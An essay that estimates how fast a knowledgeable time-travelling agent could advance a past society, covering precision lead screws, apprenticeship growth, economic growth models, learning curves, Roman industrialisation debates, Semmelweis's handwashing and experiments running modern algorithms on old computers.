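In a screw-cutting lathe, a long lead screw pushes the cutting tool along while the workpiece turns, so any unevenness in the lead screw ends up in the new screw. The idea of such a lathe was old. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* describes one in a fifteenth-century German manuscript, and Joseph Roe's 1916 history of toolmaking, excerpted at Today in Science History, reproduces French designs from long before Maudslay. An agent who brought only a drawing of the lathe would have added little, because people already had the design but lacked an accurate lead screw.

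Henry Maudslay made his first screw threads without copying an existing screw. Around 1800 he built a tool that held a knife at a slant against a turning rod of hardwood or soft metal, so that the knife cut a spiral groove along the rod. According to the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*, these soft screws then served as temporary lead screws for cutting steel ones.

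The next task was to remove the errors. The London instrument maker Jesse Ramsden had done this in the 1770s with a lead screw whose pitch was 1 percent out. Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden* explains that he connected it to the workpiece through gears with 198 and 200 teeth, which differ by the same 1 percent. Correcting smaller errors this way takes gears with more teeth. One of Maudslay's screws, about seven feet long, was out by a little under a sixteenth of an inch, which would have required gears with a thousand teeth or more. Holtzapffel's *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* describes how Maudslay instead mounted the tool on a lever whose long arm, ten times the length of the short one, followed a straight bar. Setting the bar an inch out of line moved the tool by only a tenth of an inch, so even a rough adjustment of the bar gave a fine correction.

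That removed an error in total length but not unevenness along the screw. To correct the unevenness, Maudslay used different parts of the lead screw in turn, or reversed it end for end. He also linked two lead screws with a bar and drove the tool from the middle of the bar, so that only half of each screw's error reached the tool. By 1810 he and a friend named Barton had each made a 15-inch screw by a different method, and the two screws agreed along their whole length. The instrument maker Edward Troughton then examined them under microscopes and found errors of every kind. Both men went back to work and, Holtzapffel reports, eventually succeeded.

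An agent could explain all this in a week. That would avoid the false starts, and especially the long period in which nobody saw a reason to try, but much of the scraping, cutting and measuring would still have to be done. Ramsden built his first machine for marking the scales of instruments around 1766, with an error of three seconds of arc. He needed about nine more years to produce the second, which had an error of under half a second, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. Whitworth's measuring system of 1840 came about 75 years after the first machine. A well-run workshop with full instructions might make the same progress in ten or twenty years, though this is a guess.

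In the 1980s the American machinist David Gingery published a series of books on building a metalworking shop from scrap, starting with a charcoal foundry and using its castings to make a lathe. Many readers have since done this at home, which is some evidence that a person can build machine tools starting from simple equipment. But they had scrap aluminium and could buy bolts, while a medieval smith would have to start by making the metal.

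### Teachers who train teachers

Expanding from one good workshop to an industry requires training more skilled workers, which can take years. When the British government's Commissioners of Longitude paid Ramsden £615 for his dividing machine, he agreed to teach up to ten people how to make and use it over the next two years, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Ramsden's Machine* (1815). His pupils presumably already knew how to file brass, so beginners would probably have needed longer. Whitworth spent twelve years moving from one engineering shop to another before he opened his own.

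Suppose the agent trains five machinists, and each machinist takes two apprentices for seven years. The number triples every seven years, so it takes 49 years to pass 10,000, ignoring deaths. Cutting the apprenticeship to four years would bring this down to 28 years. Larger classes would help too, but pupils need lathes to practise on, and these are scarce at first. Teachers also have to stop making things while they teach, just as tools being used to make more tools can't be used to build ships. If the flat plates and screws take ten or twenty years, training enough people to use them could well take longer.

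### Fifty times richer

Economists usually measure the combined result of these steps as income per person. Today's rich countries are very roughly fifty times richer than most societies before 1700. At a growth rate of *r* a year, a fifty-fold rise takes ln 50 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years.

| Growth per person | Years to grow fifty-fold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 393 | Faster than Britain in the early Industrial Revolution |
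| 2% | 198 | About the long-run rate of the United States |
| 5% | 80 | A little below South Korea's average from 1960 to 2024 |
| 7.4% | 55 | South Korea from 1960 to 2000 |
| 8% | 51 | China from 1978 to 2024 |
| 10% | 41 | No country for anything like this long |

The East Asian rates come from World Bank figures published by FRED, an American central bank's data service. In *Constant GDP per capita for China*, income per person rises 34-fold in 46 years. In *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*, it rises 17-fold in 40 years, then grows only about 3 percent a year after 2000.

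Sustained growth this fast is rare. *The Growth Report* counts 13 economies since 1950 that grew by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker, 2012) found 33 cases since 1960 of growth of at least 10 percent a year, but included periods as short as eight years. Both counts use total output, so output per person grew more slowly wherever the population was rising.

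East Asian countries grew by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. This catch-up growth is the closest modern parallel to an economy with a hindsight agent, but these countries could also buy foreign machines and sell to rich foreigners. When Hyundai started building large ships in South Korea in the early 1970s, it worked from Scottish drawings and had a Greek customer for its first tankers before it had finished the shipyard. An agent in the year 1000 might supply the drawings, but the society would have to make its own cranes and steel plate, and there would be no rich countries to sell to.

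South Korea's growth slowed partly because it ran out of methods to copy. A medieval society with a modern library would have many more to copy, so it might keep growing for longer. It seems unlikely to grow faster than China did while making all its own equipment with human workers, though robots that build factories would be a different case. Even 5 percent a year for 80 years would be extraordinary, so one or two centuries seems a more reasonable estimate for the whole economy to catch up, although particular industries could do so much sooner.

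### What the Solow model implies

A standard economic model gives a separate estimate of how quickly capital can catch up with new knowledge. Robert Solow, one of the economists behind the turnpike theorem, published it in 1956. In the usual version,

*Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, usually about a third. People invest a fixed share of what they produce. The workforce grows at a rate *n*, technology improves at a rate *g*, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year.

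After a jump in *A*, the society has too little capital for its new methods. It builds more, but each addition raises output by less than the one before, until investment only just covers wear and the needs of new workers and new methods. Near that point, the remaining gap shrinks each year by about

(1 − α)(*n* + *g* + δ).

The sum in the second bracket is the rate at which the old capital stock shrinks relative to the economy, as machines wear out and growth dilutes what is left. If the sum is 6 percent a year and α is a third, the gap shrinks by 4 percent a year and halves in about 17 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.04).

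Skills take time to build up too. The economists Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil added them to the model as a second kind of capital in *The Empirics of Economic Growth* (1992). If skills also have an exponent of a third, the gap closes at only 2 percent a year, and closing half of it takes about 35 years. Mankiw, Romer and Weil also compared growth across countries between 1960 and 1985. In their widest sample, of 98 countries, poor countries did not grow faster than rich ones on average, even though the same books were in principle available to all of them. Once they allowed for differences in investment, population growth and schooling, poor countries did catch up, at rates that imply 34 to 51 years to close half the gap. McQuinn and Whelan argue in *Conditional Convergence Revisited* that standard methods underestimate the speed, so the true time may be shorter.

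An ancient economy would probably grow more slowly than the model predicts, because the model lets new knowledge raise output before anyone has built the machines to use it. If *A* rises fifty-fold, the equation makes output rise immediately by a factor of 50^(2/3), or about 14. An immediate gain makes some sense for a better factory layout, but a village with ox-ploughs and hand looms cannot use the methods of a tractor plant.

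In the model, people can also turn any output into any kind of capital. Medieval output was mostly food, and a king with a full granary cannot exchange the grain for lathes if nobody makes them. The 6 percent is also a modern figure. With almost no growth in population or technology and 4 percent wear, closing half the gap would take 26 years, or 52 if skills count as capital. Faster population growth raises the speed in the formula, but more people then have to share the food and tools. If the extra food mostly feeds more children, income per person may hardly rise.

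### Learning curves

A workshop's first machine usually costs far more than its hundredth. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, the cost of the *x*th unit is

*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) × *x*^(−*w*),

and the fall in cost with each doubling, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−*w*). For Wright's aeroplanes it was 20 percent, the figure that *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) also uses. At that rate, the thousandth aeroplane costs about 11 percent as much as the first.

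The curve alone doesn't show what caused those savings. If they came only from practice, instructions could not replace it, and the agent's society would have to build the thousand aeroplanes. But research spending also lowers costs, and in a model whose only factor is production, those reductions appear to come from production. Production and time are also hard to separate. In most industries total output grows smoothly year after year, so, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) explains, a steady fall in cost over time looks almost the same as learning from production.

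The Second World War helps separate the effects of production experience and outside technical progress on costs, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of weapons for reasons that had little to do with cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used a large collection of wartime data and found that the two contributed about equally to falling costs. An agent could carry back the outside progress. If it accounts for half of the fall on a logarithmic scale, an aeroplane whose cost would eventually drop to 11 percent of its original level could start at about 33 percent, and production experience would have to bring it down from there.

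Some gains that seem to come from experience have other causes. At Calship, a wartime shipyard in California, the first Liberty cargo ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and about three years later the fastest took 406,000, according to ATD (2005), an American association for workplace training. Economists long treated the Liberty ships as a classic case of learning by doing. Thompson (1997) re-examined the records in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* and found that Calship's gains were strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous cracks. An agent could have warned the yard about brittle steel and square hatch corners, but the yard would still have had to get the extra equipment.

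Instructions can cover the order of assembly, the design of jigs that hold parts in place, and the mistakes that earlier builders recorded. Workers still have to find out how the local ore behaves, which supplier sends bad castings and how to do the job quickly, and they can lose this knowledge. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that what organisations learn from production fades rapidly. A kingdom that builds one steam engine every ten years might have to relearn much of the job each time, so the agent should prefer a few products that workshops can make continuously.

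### How many people a technology needs

A small population can struggle to keep the skills it has. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and that a large group makes up for this because a few of its pupils do better. In a group with few teachers, each death or poor pupil matters more. People in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, lost the ability to make seaworthy canoes, though their ancestors had arrived in them.

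A rough calculation gives a lower limit on the population needed to sustain a given level of technology. If that level needs 5,000 separate trades, with at least 20 people in each so that the skill survives bad luck, it needs 100,000 specialists. If half the population works and a fifth of the workers are free from farming, the population must be at least a million. If four-fifths of the workers are free, 250,000 people are enough. The numbers of trades and practitioners are illustrative, but the calculation shows why better farming also reduces the population required.

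Products that need large organisations, however few people buy them, also raise the requirement. In 2023 one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. It had over 40,000 employees and thousands of suppliers, and its machines were useful only to chip factories that cost billions of dollars. The market of a medieval kingdom of two million people could not support such a company. Steam engines require a much smaller population. Great Britain had about 10 million people in 1801, while the Roman Empire at its height had perhaps 60 million. Rome therefore probably had enough people for steam engines but fewer to spare from farming, and Britain could also draw on cotton and customers from overseas.

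### Rebuilding industry after a collapse

A related question in the study of the collapse of civilisation is how long later generations would take to industrialise again if a catastrophe ended both industry and farming. They would still have ruins to examine and perhaps books to explain them. One published estimate treats the start of industry as a chance event with an average wait of roughly 10,000 years, the time between the first farms and the first factories. This gives a 90 percent range of 500 to 30,000 years. If only one rerun of history in ten would have industrialised within 10,000 years, the average wait is about 90,000 years.

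The estimate then multiplies the speed by a factor for each thing that would differ the second time.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less the resources already used up | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, helped by hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
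| Possible dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | About 3 to 90 times |

The result is 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if historical progress depended on good luck. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the most speculative factor. Without that factor, the first range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

The factor for knowledge seems too low. If people mostly waited for somebody to have the right ideas, a society with a full set of instructions that it trusts does not have to wait for chance discoveries and needs only the time for building and training. A more optimistic estimate based on this argument is about 200 years, with one century to get back to something like ancient Athens and another to copy industrial machines from diagrams and surviving examples. The growth arithmetic gives a similar figure at 2 percent a year, although the two calculations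 have little in common.

Survivors of a collapse would face different shortages from a hindsight agent. Much of the easily reached coal has already been mined, whereas an agent in the year 1000 would find it untouched. But survivors could melt down scrap instead of smelting ore, and one good lead screw from a ruined workshop would spare them most of the work Maudslay did to make an accurate one. They would also need books, because surviving objects don't always show how they were made. Builders largely lost the method of making Roman concrete for centuries, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

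## Whether a society adopts what it is offered

Workshops that can make a new machine will keep making it only if customers have a reason to pay for it and nobody powerful stops them. Rome is the most discussed test case. It had large cities, busy trade and capable engineers, and Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered toy under Roman rule, yet Rome never industrialised.

### Would a steam engine have paid in Rome?

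The historian Bret Devereaux argues in his blog series *Collections* that the first useful steam engines made economic sense almost nowhere outside Britain. Newcomen's engine let low-pressure steam into a cylinder and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine used so much fuel that it was cheaper than men or horses only at a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing.

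Britain had deep coal mines partly because it had few trees. Only about 15 percent of England was still wooded by the year 1000. From the sixteenth century people increasingly heated their homes with coal. Once miners had used up the seams near the surface, they had to dig into ground that flooded. Mine owners therefore paid for Newcomen's engine to pump out the water while engineers were still improving it. James Watt's engine of 1776 burned far less fuel, and later versions could turn a shaft smoothly, so owners could use them away from the mines.

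They still needed an industry that was short of rotary power. Once the fibre was ready, spinning took at least 80 percent of the labour in traditional cloth-making, and the flying shuttle had made thread even scarcer by speeding up the weavers. The spinning jenny of 1765 let one person spin several threads at once. Factory owners could install as many spinning machines as they had power to drive.

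Rome had little of this. Romans heated mainly with wood and charcoal, spun thread on hand-held spindles, and wove on looms that Devereaux thinks were about a tenth as efficient as one with a flying shuttle. Their deep mines mostly produced precious metals, so they had no cheap coal at the pithead. European cannon founders had also spent three centuries learning to make strong cylinders, which the Romans had no reason to do. Devereaux thinks that Romans with complete drawings of Newcomen's engine would have needed new metalworking methods to build it, unless they cast every part in bronze. He also thinks they would have had no profitable use for the finished engine.

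A rough calculation shows how closely fuel costs tied the engine to the mine. Suppose an engine replaces workers who cost 40 coins a day, while its own upkeep costs 10. It burns *q* tonnes of coal a day. A tonne costs one coin at the pit, plus half a coin for each kilometre it travels. The engine breaks even at the distance *d* where

*q* × (1 + *d*/2) = 30.

An engine that burns 5 tonnes of coal a day is profitable only within 10 kilometres of the pit, but one that burns a quarter as much is profitable within 46 kilometres. The prices behind these distances are invented, but Watt's engine did use roughly a quarter as much fuel as early Newcomen engines. An agent could offer Watt's design from the start, without needing coal miners to support decades of improvement. This weakens Devereaux's argument about demand, though Watt's design also needed a more accurately bored cylinder.

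The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replies that Rome had more of the ingredients than Devereaux acknowledges. It ruled Britain, including the coalfields, for over 300 years. Miners in southern Spain used series of large wheels to lift water out of the mines. Water power drove saws, bellows, ore hammers and grain mills that fed tens of thousands of people. Some potteries could fire 40,000 pots at once, so they might have bought a lot of coal.

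This shows that Rome had both coal and work for engines, but not that the two were in the same place. The flooded mines were in Spain, and carrying British coal to them would have been expensive. The mills already had water wheels, which need no fuel. However, coal may have mattered less than Devereaux supposes. One of his readers cited an estimate that replacing coal with firewood would have reduced England's output by about 5 percent. Another replied that losing 5 percent is serious when most of a country's output is food that people need to survive.

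Slavery is another popular explanation, on the grounds that cheap labour makes machines pointless. Maxwell Tabarrok doubts this, because slaves were still expensive and American slaveholders were quick to adopt the cotton gin. He thinks slavery did more harm by making manual work shameful, so that successful merchants bought country estates instead of improving their workshops. He considers the lack of printing the most important obstacle. Roman craftsmen already made wine and olive presses, and cheap books could have spread technical knowledge to people who worked with their hands. But China's history suggests that printing was probably not the only thing missing.

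In *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, published on The Roots of Progress, Crawford thinks that Devereaux makes the path to industry too narrow. He finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial, even 1,000 years later, if Britain had lacked coal. But he also thinks Rome was nowhere near industrialising. It lacked cast iron, windmills, spinning wheels and Arabic numerals, and its farms were so unproductive that there was little point in mechanising manufacture first. In his view, wealth, knowledge, markets and communications help one another advance, and in Rome they were all advancing slowly. He added in a reply to readers that even ideal social institutions would not have made the ancient world ready to industrialise.

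Complete engine drawings would have a different effect in each account. The last column of the table is an inference from each writer's argument.

| Account | What the drawings would change | What would still be missing | Better first project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devereaux | Save decades of design work | Good cylinders, deep coal mines, spinning machines | Faster spinning and weaving |
| Maxwell Tabarrok | Supply one of many missing ideas | Cheap books, respect for craft work | A printing press |
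| Crawford | Very little at first | Cast iron, productive farms, wide markets | Farm tools and arithmetic |

None of the three gives an agent much reason to begin with the engine. The better first projects are all cheaper, and an agent could try several at once.

### How a stranger gains authority

To begin any of these projects, the agent needs money or a powerful friend. *How would you take over Rome*, a discussion the blogger Yvain started on the forum LessWrong, collected dozens of plans for getting them. In its scenario, a visitor arrives in AD 1 with no citizenship and enough money to live like a patrician for a year. The visitor also has all human knowledge as of 2012, perfect Latin, unlimited willpower and the tactical skill of Caesar, and must become emperor or conquer the city to win. Even on these generous terms, several contributors thought that gaining control of people would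 be harder than the technology.

Prophecy is the fastest way to impress a ruler. One contributor would visit the future emperor Tiberius on Rhodes and predict the deaths that would make him heir. Another would warn the Chinese court that the Yellow River was about to change course. The river would do so whatever the court decided, but political predictions become unreliable once people act on them, because a visitor who backed the winning side in one or two conflicts would change who fought the next.

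Medicine would remain useful for longer. A contributor suggested healing an aristocrat's favourite slave, which would win a patron without threatening anyone. Another's prediction that penicillin alone would make the visitor the richest person in Rome is optimistic, because chemists took more than a decade after Alexander Fleming noticed the mould in 1928 to purify enough for patients. Treating severe diarrhoea with clean water, salt and honey would be a much easier demonstration.

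Business takes longer and usually needs a patron too. A printer would need paper as well as type, and a book that many people already wanted. Official edicts and school texts might do, but the printer would first have to convince sceptical officials, and probably could not fund the demonstration from a year's living money. One contributor proposed affordable glazed pottery instead. The longest-term plan was to make a fortune, get adopted by one leading family, marry into another and rise through public office, ideally to a general's command. This might take half a lifetime, but it would give the agent legal authority to have roads, mines and workshops built.

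### Imitators and frightened rulers

The longest dispute was over a plan to buy an estate in Spain, raise its harvests with better ploughs, fertiliser and irrigation, and spend the profits on wagons, air rifles and eventually aircraft. The plan also relied on the horse collar, which was a doubtful choice. According to a summary that another contributor found, experiments with accurate copies of ancient harness suggest that Roman horses could already pull nearly as much without it, although the collar did make them more useful for ploughing.

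Critics objected that any well-educated Roman could understand and copy most of these devices, and that a greedy neighbour could bribe a guard or hire away a smith. The planner answered that knowing about a rifle is very different from being able to make one. Under the plan, each worker would learn a single task and guards would keep the smiths on the estate. The planner thought a lead of about five years would be enough, and would let the simpler techniques spread freely because richer neighbours would be better customers.

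Both sides have a point, but about different technologies, since the cotton gin was easy to copy and the TEA laser was not. An agent might therefore give away ploughs and pulleys, which would earn some goodwill, and rely on the other technologies being hard to copy. That protection would end when a trained worker left. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

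Secrecy also attracts attention. One critic pointed out that a crowd of metalsmiths working behind guards would soon bring the provincial governor. The emperor would then order the visitor to hand over the weapons, and refusing would be rebellion. Another contributor retold a Roman story about a glassmaker who showed Tiberius a vase that dented instead of breaking. After confirming that nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius had him killed because he feared the material would reduce the value of gold and silver. Pliny, one of the ancient writers who recorded it, doubted the story, though it was widely repeated.

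There is better evidence that established interests obstruct their competitors. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, the economists Comin and Hobijn (2009) studied 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They found that political institutions that make it easier or harder to erect barriers matter most for technologies that compete with an older one. They had predicted this because lobbies have most to gain from blocking those technologies. An agent choosing between two equally useful inventions should therefore start with the one that puts nobody out of work, such as anaesthesia, rather than one like a spinning machine, which threatens every household that sells thread.

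### Hand-washing in Vienna

Even a cheap practice that saves lives can meet strong resistance. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician at Vienna's General Hospital, had the staff of one maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The doctors and students in this clinic also dissected corpses, while the midwives in the second clinic did not. Semmelweis believed the doctors were causing childbed fever, a deadly infection, by carrying particles from the corpses on their hands. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) recalculated the mortality in the doctors' clinic.

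| Period | Women | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing began mid-month) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

If the women in the last group had died at the 1840–1846 rate, there would have been about 700 deaths instead of 122. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, mortality was 1.3 percent in both clinics.

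Deaths also fell in the winter of 1846–1847, before anyone washed, which seems to count against Semmelweis. He explained that another doctor, who rarely did autopsies, had replaced him for those months, and deaths rose again when he returned. The records have other weaknesses. Healthier women tried to avoid the doctors' clinic, and before the washing began the hospital had sometimes moved sick patients to other wards, where their deaths did not count towards the clinic's total. Stang and colleagues calculate that for continued transfers to explain the low figure for 1848, another 360 women would have had to die elsewhere, eight times the number of recorded deaths, which they consider unrealistic.

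Most European professors nevertheless rejected Semmelweis's theory, and historians disagree about why. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, emphasise the poor first impression. In late 1847 a colleague published results showing mortality of 3.04 percent for the seven months since June. The staff had not at first washed between patients, and infection had spread to others from a woman with an infected tumour. Mortality for the five months before the washing was understated, at 5.6 percent instead of 7.8, because Semmelweis's table gave 912 births in February, almost certainly a mistake for 312. His superior, Johann Klein, dismissed the improvement as natural variation. The much better results for 1848 did not appear in full until Semmelweis's book of 1861.

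Lynøe and colleagues also point to the doctors' pride. Accepting the results would have meant admitting that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. Other historians put more weight on Semmelweis's claim that all cases had the same cause, when most doctors believed there were many causes. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis*, he refused to publish after colleagues harassed him, and friends who spread his findings forgot to mention that living patients could also be a source of infection. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022), argues that he did not reason as well as his admirers believe, in which case his rejection is not very surprising.

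The opposition was mainly to the theory. Many clinics adopted the washing anyway, and *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a January 1852 notice in a medical journal, called his evidence "overwhelming testimony" that doctors could carry the disease between patients. Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery gained acceptance much faster about twenty years later. Lynøe and colleagues suggest this was partly because Lister sprayed the air above the wound, which fitted the old belief in bad air and did not blame the surgeon's hands.

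An agent who knew this history could insist on handwashing between patients from the first day, keep careful records and leave the theory for later. Sustaining the practice would be harder. After Semmelweis left Vienna, the clinic still officially required handwashing, but mortality reached 9.1 percent in 1854. He suspected that his successors had let the students ignore the rule.

### How long countries took to adopt technologies

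Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

They inferred adoption dates from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form, their equation is

log of use = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *v* − *D*),

where *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably adopted late. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

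An average hides most of this variation. In the draft, the mean was 47 years, the median was 35 and the standard deviation was 39. The method also failed fairly often. Of 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies, only 836 produced plausible and precise estimates, and nearly a third implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

Newer technologies spread faster. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

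| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The most recent figures exaggerate the trend a little, because nobody can yet observe a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 2009. Fink and colleagues estimate that even after developing economies adopt technologies, they use them about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do.

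These lags combine several causes. In Comin and Hobijn's model, producers wait because adoption is costly, and the lag is proportional to ln(1 + *B*), where *B* combines all the barriers to adoption. A high *B* could mean that buyers had never heard of the technology, could not afford it, faced a ban or had no use for it. Governments and engineers everywhere knew about solar cells long before they used them on a large scale, so most of the 56-year lag in the table must reflect their price. A country with little freight could also have had good reason to ignore railways.

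A hindsight agent with a king's support could remove some of these causes but not others. Suppose a 45-year lag consists of 10 years in which nobody knew of the technology, 10 in which a guild kept it out and 25 in which it cost more than the labour it saved. The agent could end the ignorance at once, and the king could overrule the guild. The other 25 years of delay would remain unless the agent could bring a cheaper design or the treasury was willing to pay for a machine that lost money.

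Some countries have adopted technologies far sooner than the average. Japan adopted steamships late, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than most rich countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often waited longer than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, then took up later ones about as fast as the rich countries. The average lag is therefore probably longer than a determined government would need if it could buy equipment abroad. It could also be shorter than a hindsight agent would need, because the lag in these studies starts once someone has built the first working machine, and in Rome the agent would have to build that machine too.

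## Later software on earlier computers: the exercise run as an experiment

Programmers can run later software on earlier computers, whereas nobody can give a Roman bronze founder Newcomen's drawings and see what he can build from them. An algorithm is a complete set of instructions, so it loses nothing when someone copies it to an older machine. The machine already exists, and no guild or emperor has to agree to its use. Performance is also easy to measure in errors, games won or problems solved. Experimenters can use a surviving computer, or limit the program on a new one to the memory and arithmetic the old one could have provided.

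Many of these tests produce an efficiency multiplier, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed for the same result. The tests can overstate what a hindsight agent could achieve, because experimenters write and tune their programs on modern computers, which the agent would not have. They can also understate it, because experimenters seldom spend years adapting a program to one old machine, as a stranded agent might.

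### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. A neural network is a program with many numbers in it, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the program gives the right answers for a set of examples. This network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, it misread 102 of about 2,000 test digits.

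In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to see how far he could improve it with knowledge gained since 1989. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection. With these, his copy of the 1989 method made 82 errors. He then kept the network the same size and made a series of changes, each on top of the last.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test errors |
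|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| Scoring rule designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler type of artificial neuron | 80 | 32 |

With the new scoring rule, the network got every training image right but did slightly worse on new images, because it was memorising the examples. Most of the later improvement came from two ways of reducing this memorisation. Shifting the images gave the network more variety to learn from. Dropout switched off some of the network's internal signals at random during training, so that it couldn't depend too much on any one of them.

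Altogether, errors fell by about 60 percent. The improved network would have read digits as fast as the original, but Karpathy estimated that training it in 1989 would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. The small steps in the table may be partly luck, since a count of about 80 errors can easily vary by about nine. The fall from 72 to 32 is too large to be luck alone, but Karpathy tested every change on the same digits, so the final error count may be slightly too low.

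Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A miniature transformer (the design behind today's language models) could not match the 1989 layout at the same size, and many other inventions since 1989 help only much larger networks. He concluded that he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

More training images would also have helped. With 50,000 of them, the 1989 method made 54 errors and the improved one made 24. But someone would have had to label the extra images, and training would have taken longer. The run with 54 errors made 100 passes through the images, or 5 million presentations compared with 168,000 in the original. At the Sun's speed, that would have taken about three months.

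Karpathy's laptop trained the original network in 90 seconds, so he could try an idea and drop it within minutes. An agent in 1989 would have waited days for each result, so remembering which ideas work would have been much more valuable. Dropout dates from 2012 and the first version of Adam from 2014, so the agent would have introduced both more than 20 years early. In accuracy, the agent would have been less than nine years ahead. Karpathy's best error rate was 1.2 percent, and by 1998 LeCun and colleagues had rates below 1 percent on MNIST, using larger images and a larger network.

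### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

Karpathy only estimated how long the old workstation would take. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran later SAT solvers on a real old machine. A SAT solver is given a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and has to find values that satisfy every condition or establish that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

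Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019. They ran all six on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers | 94 | 191 |

Later software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the later computer. The two combinations tie at 124 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solved it. For these problems, then, two decades of knowledge about writing solvers helped about as much as two decades of hardware improvements.

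Newer software also helped more on the new computer, where it added 111 solved problems, than on the old one, where it added 41. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 solver competition, solved more problems than any other program on the new computer (195) but only 77 on the old one, where Grasp, from 1996, solved 73. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19 was too closely tuned to modern hardware. An agent who took MapleSat19 back to 1999 would therefore have solved only four more problems than with Grasp, while one who chose Glucose, from 2016, would have solved 106 in total.

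These numbers depend on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues avoided sets that were trivial for new solvers or hopeless for old machines, and a harder or easier set could have favoured either side.

### Chess on a home computer

In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how small a computer could have done the same with better software.

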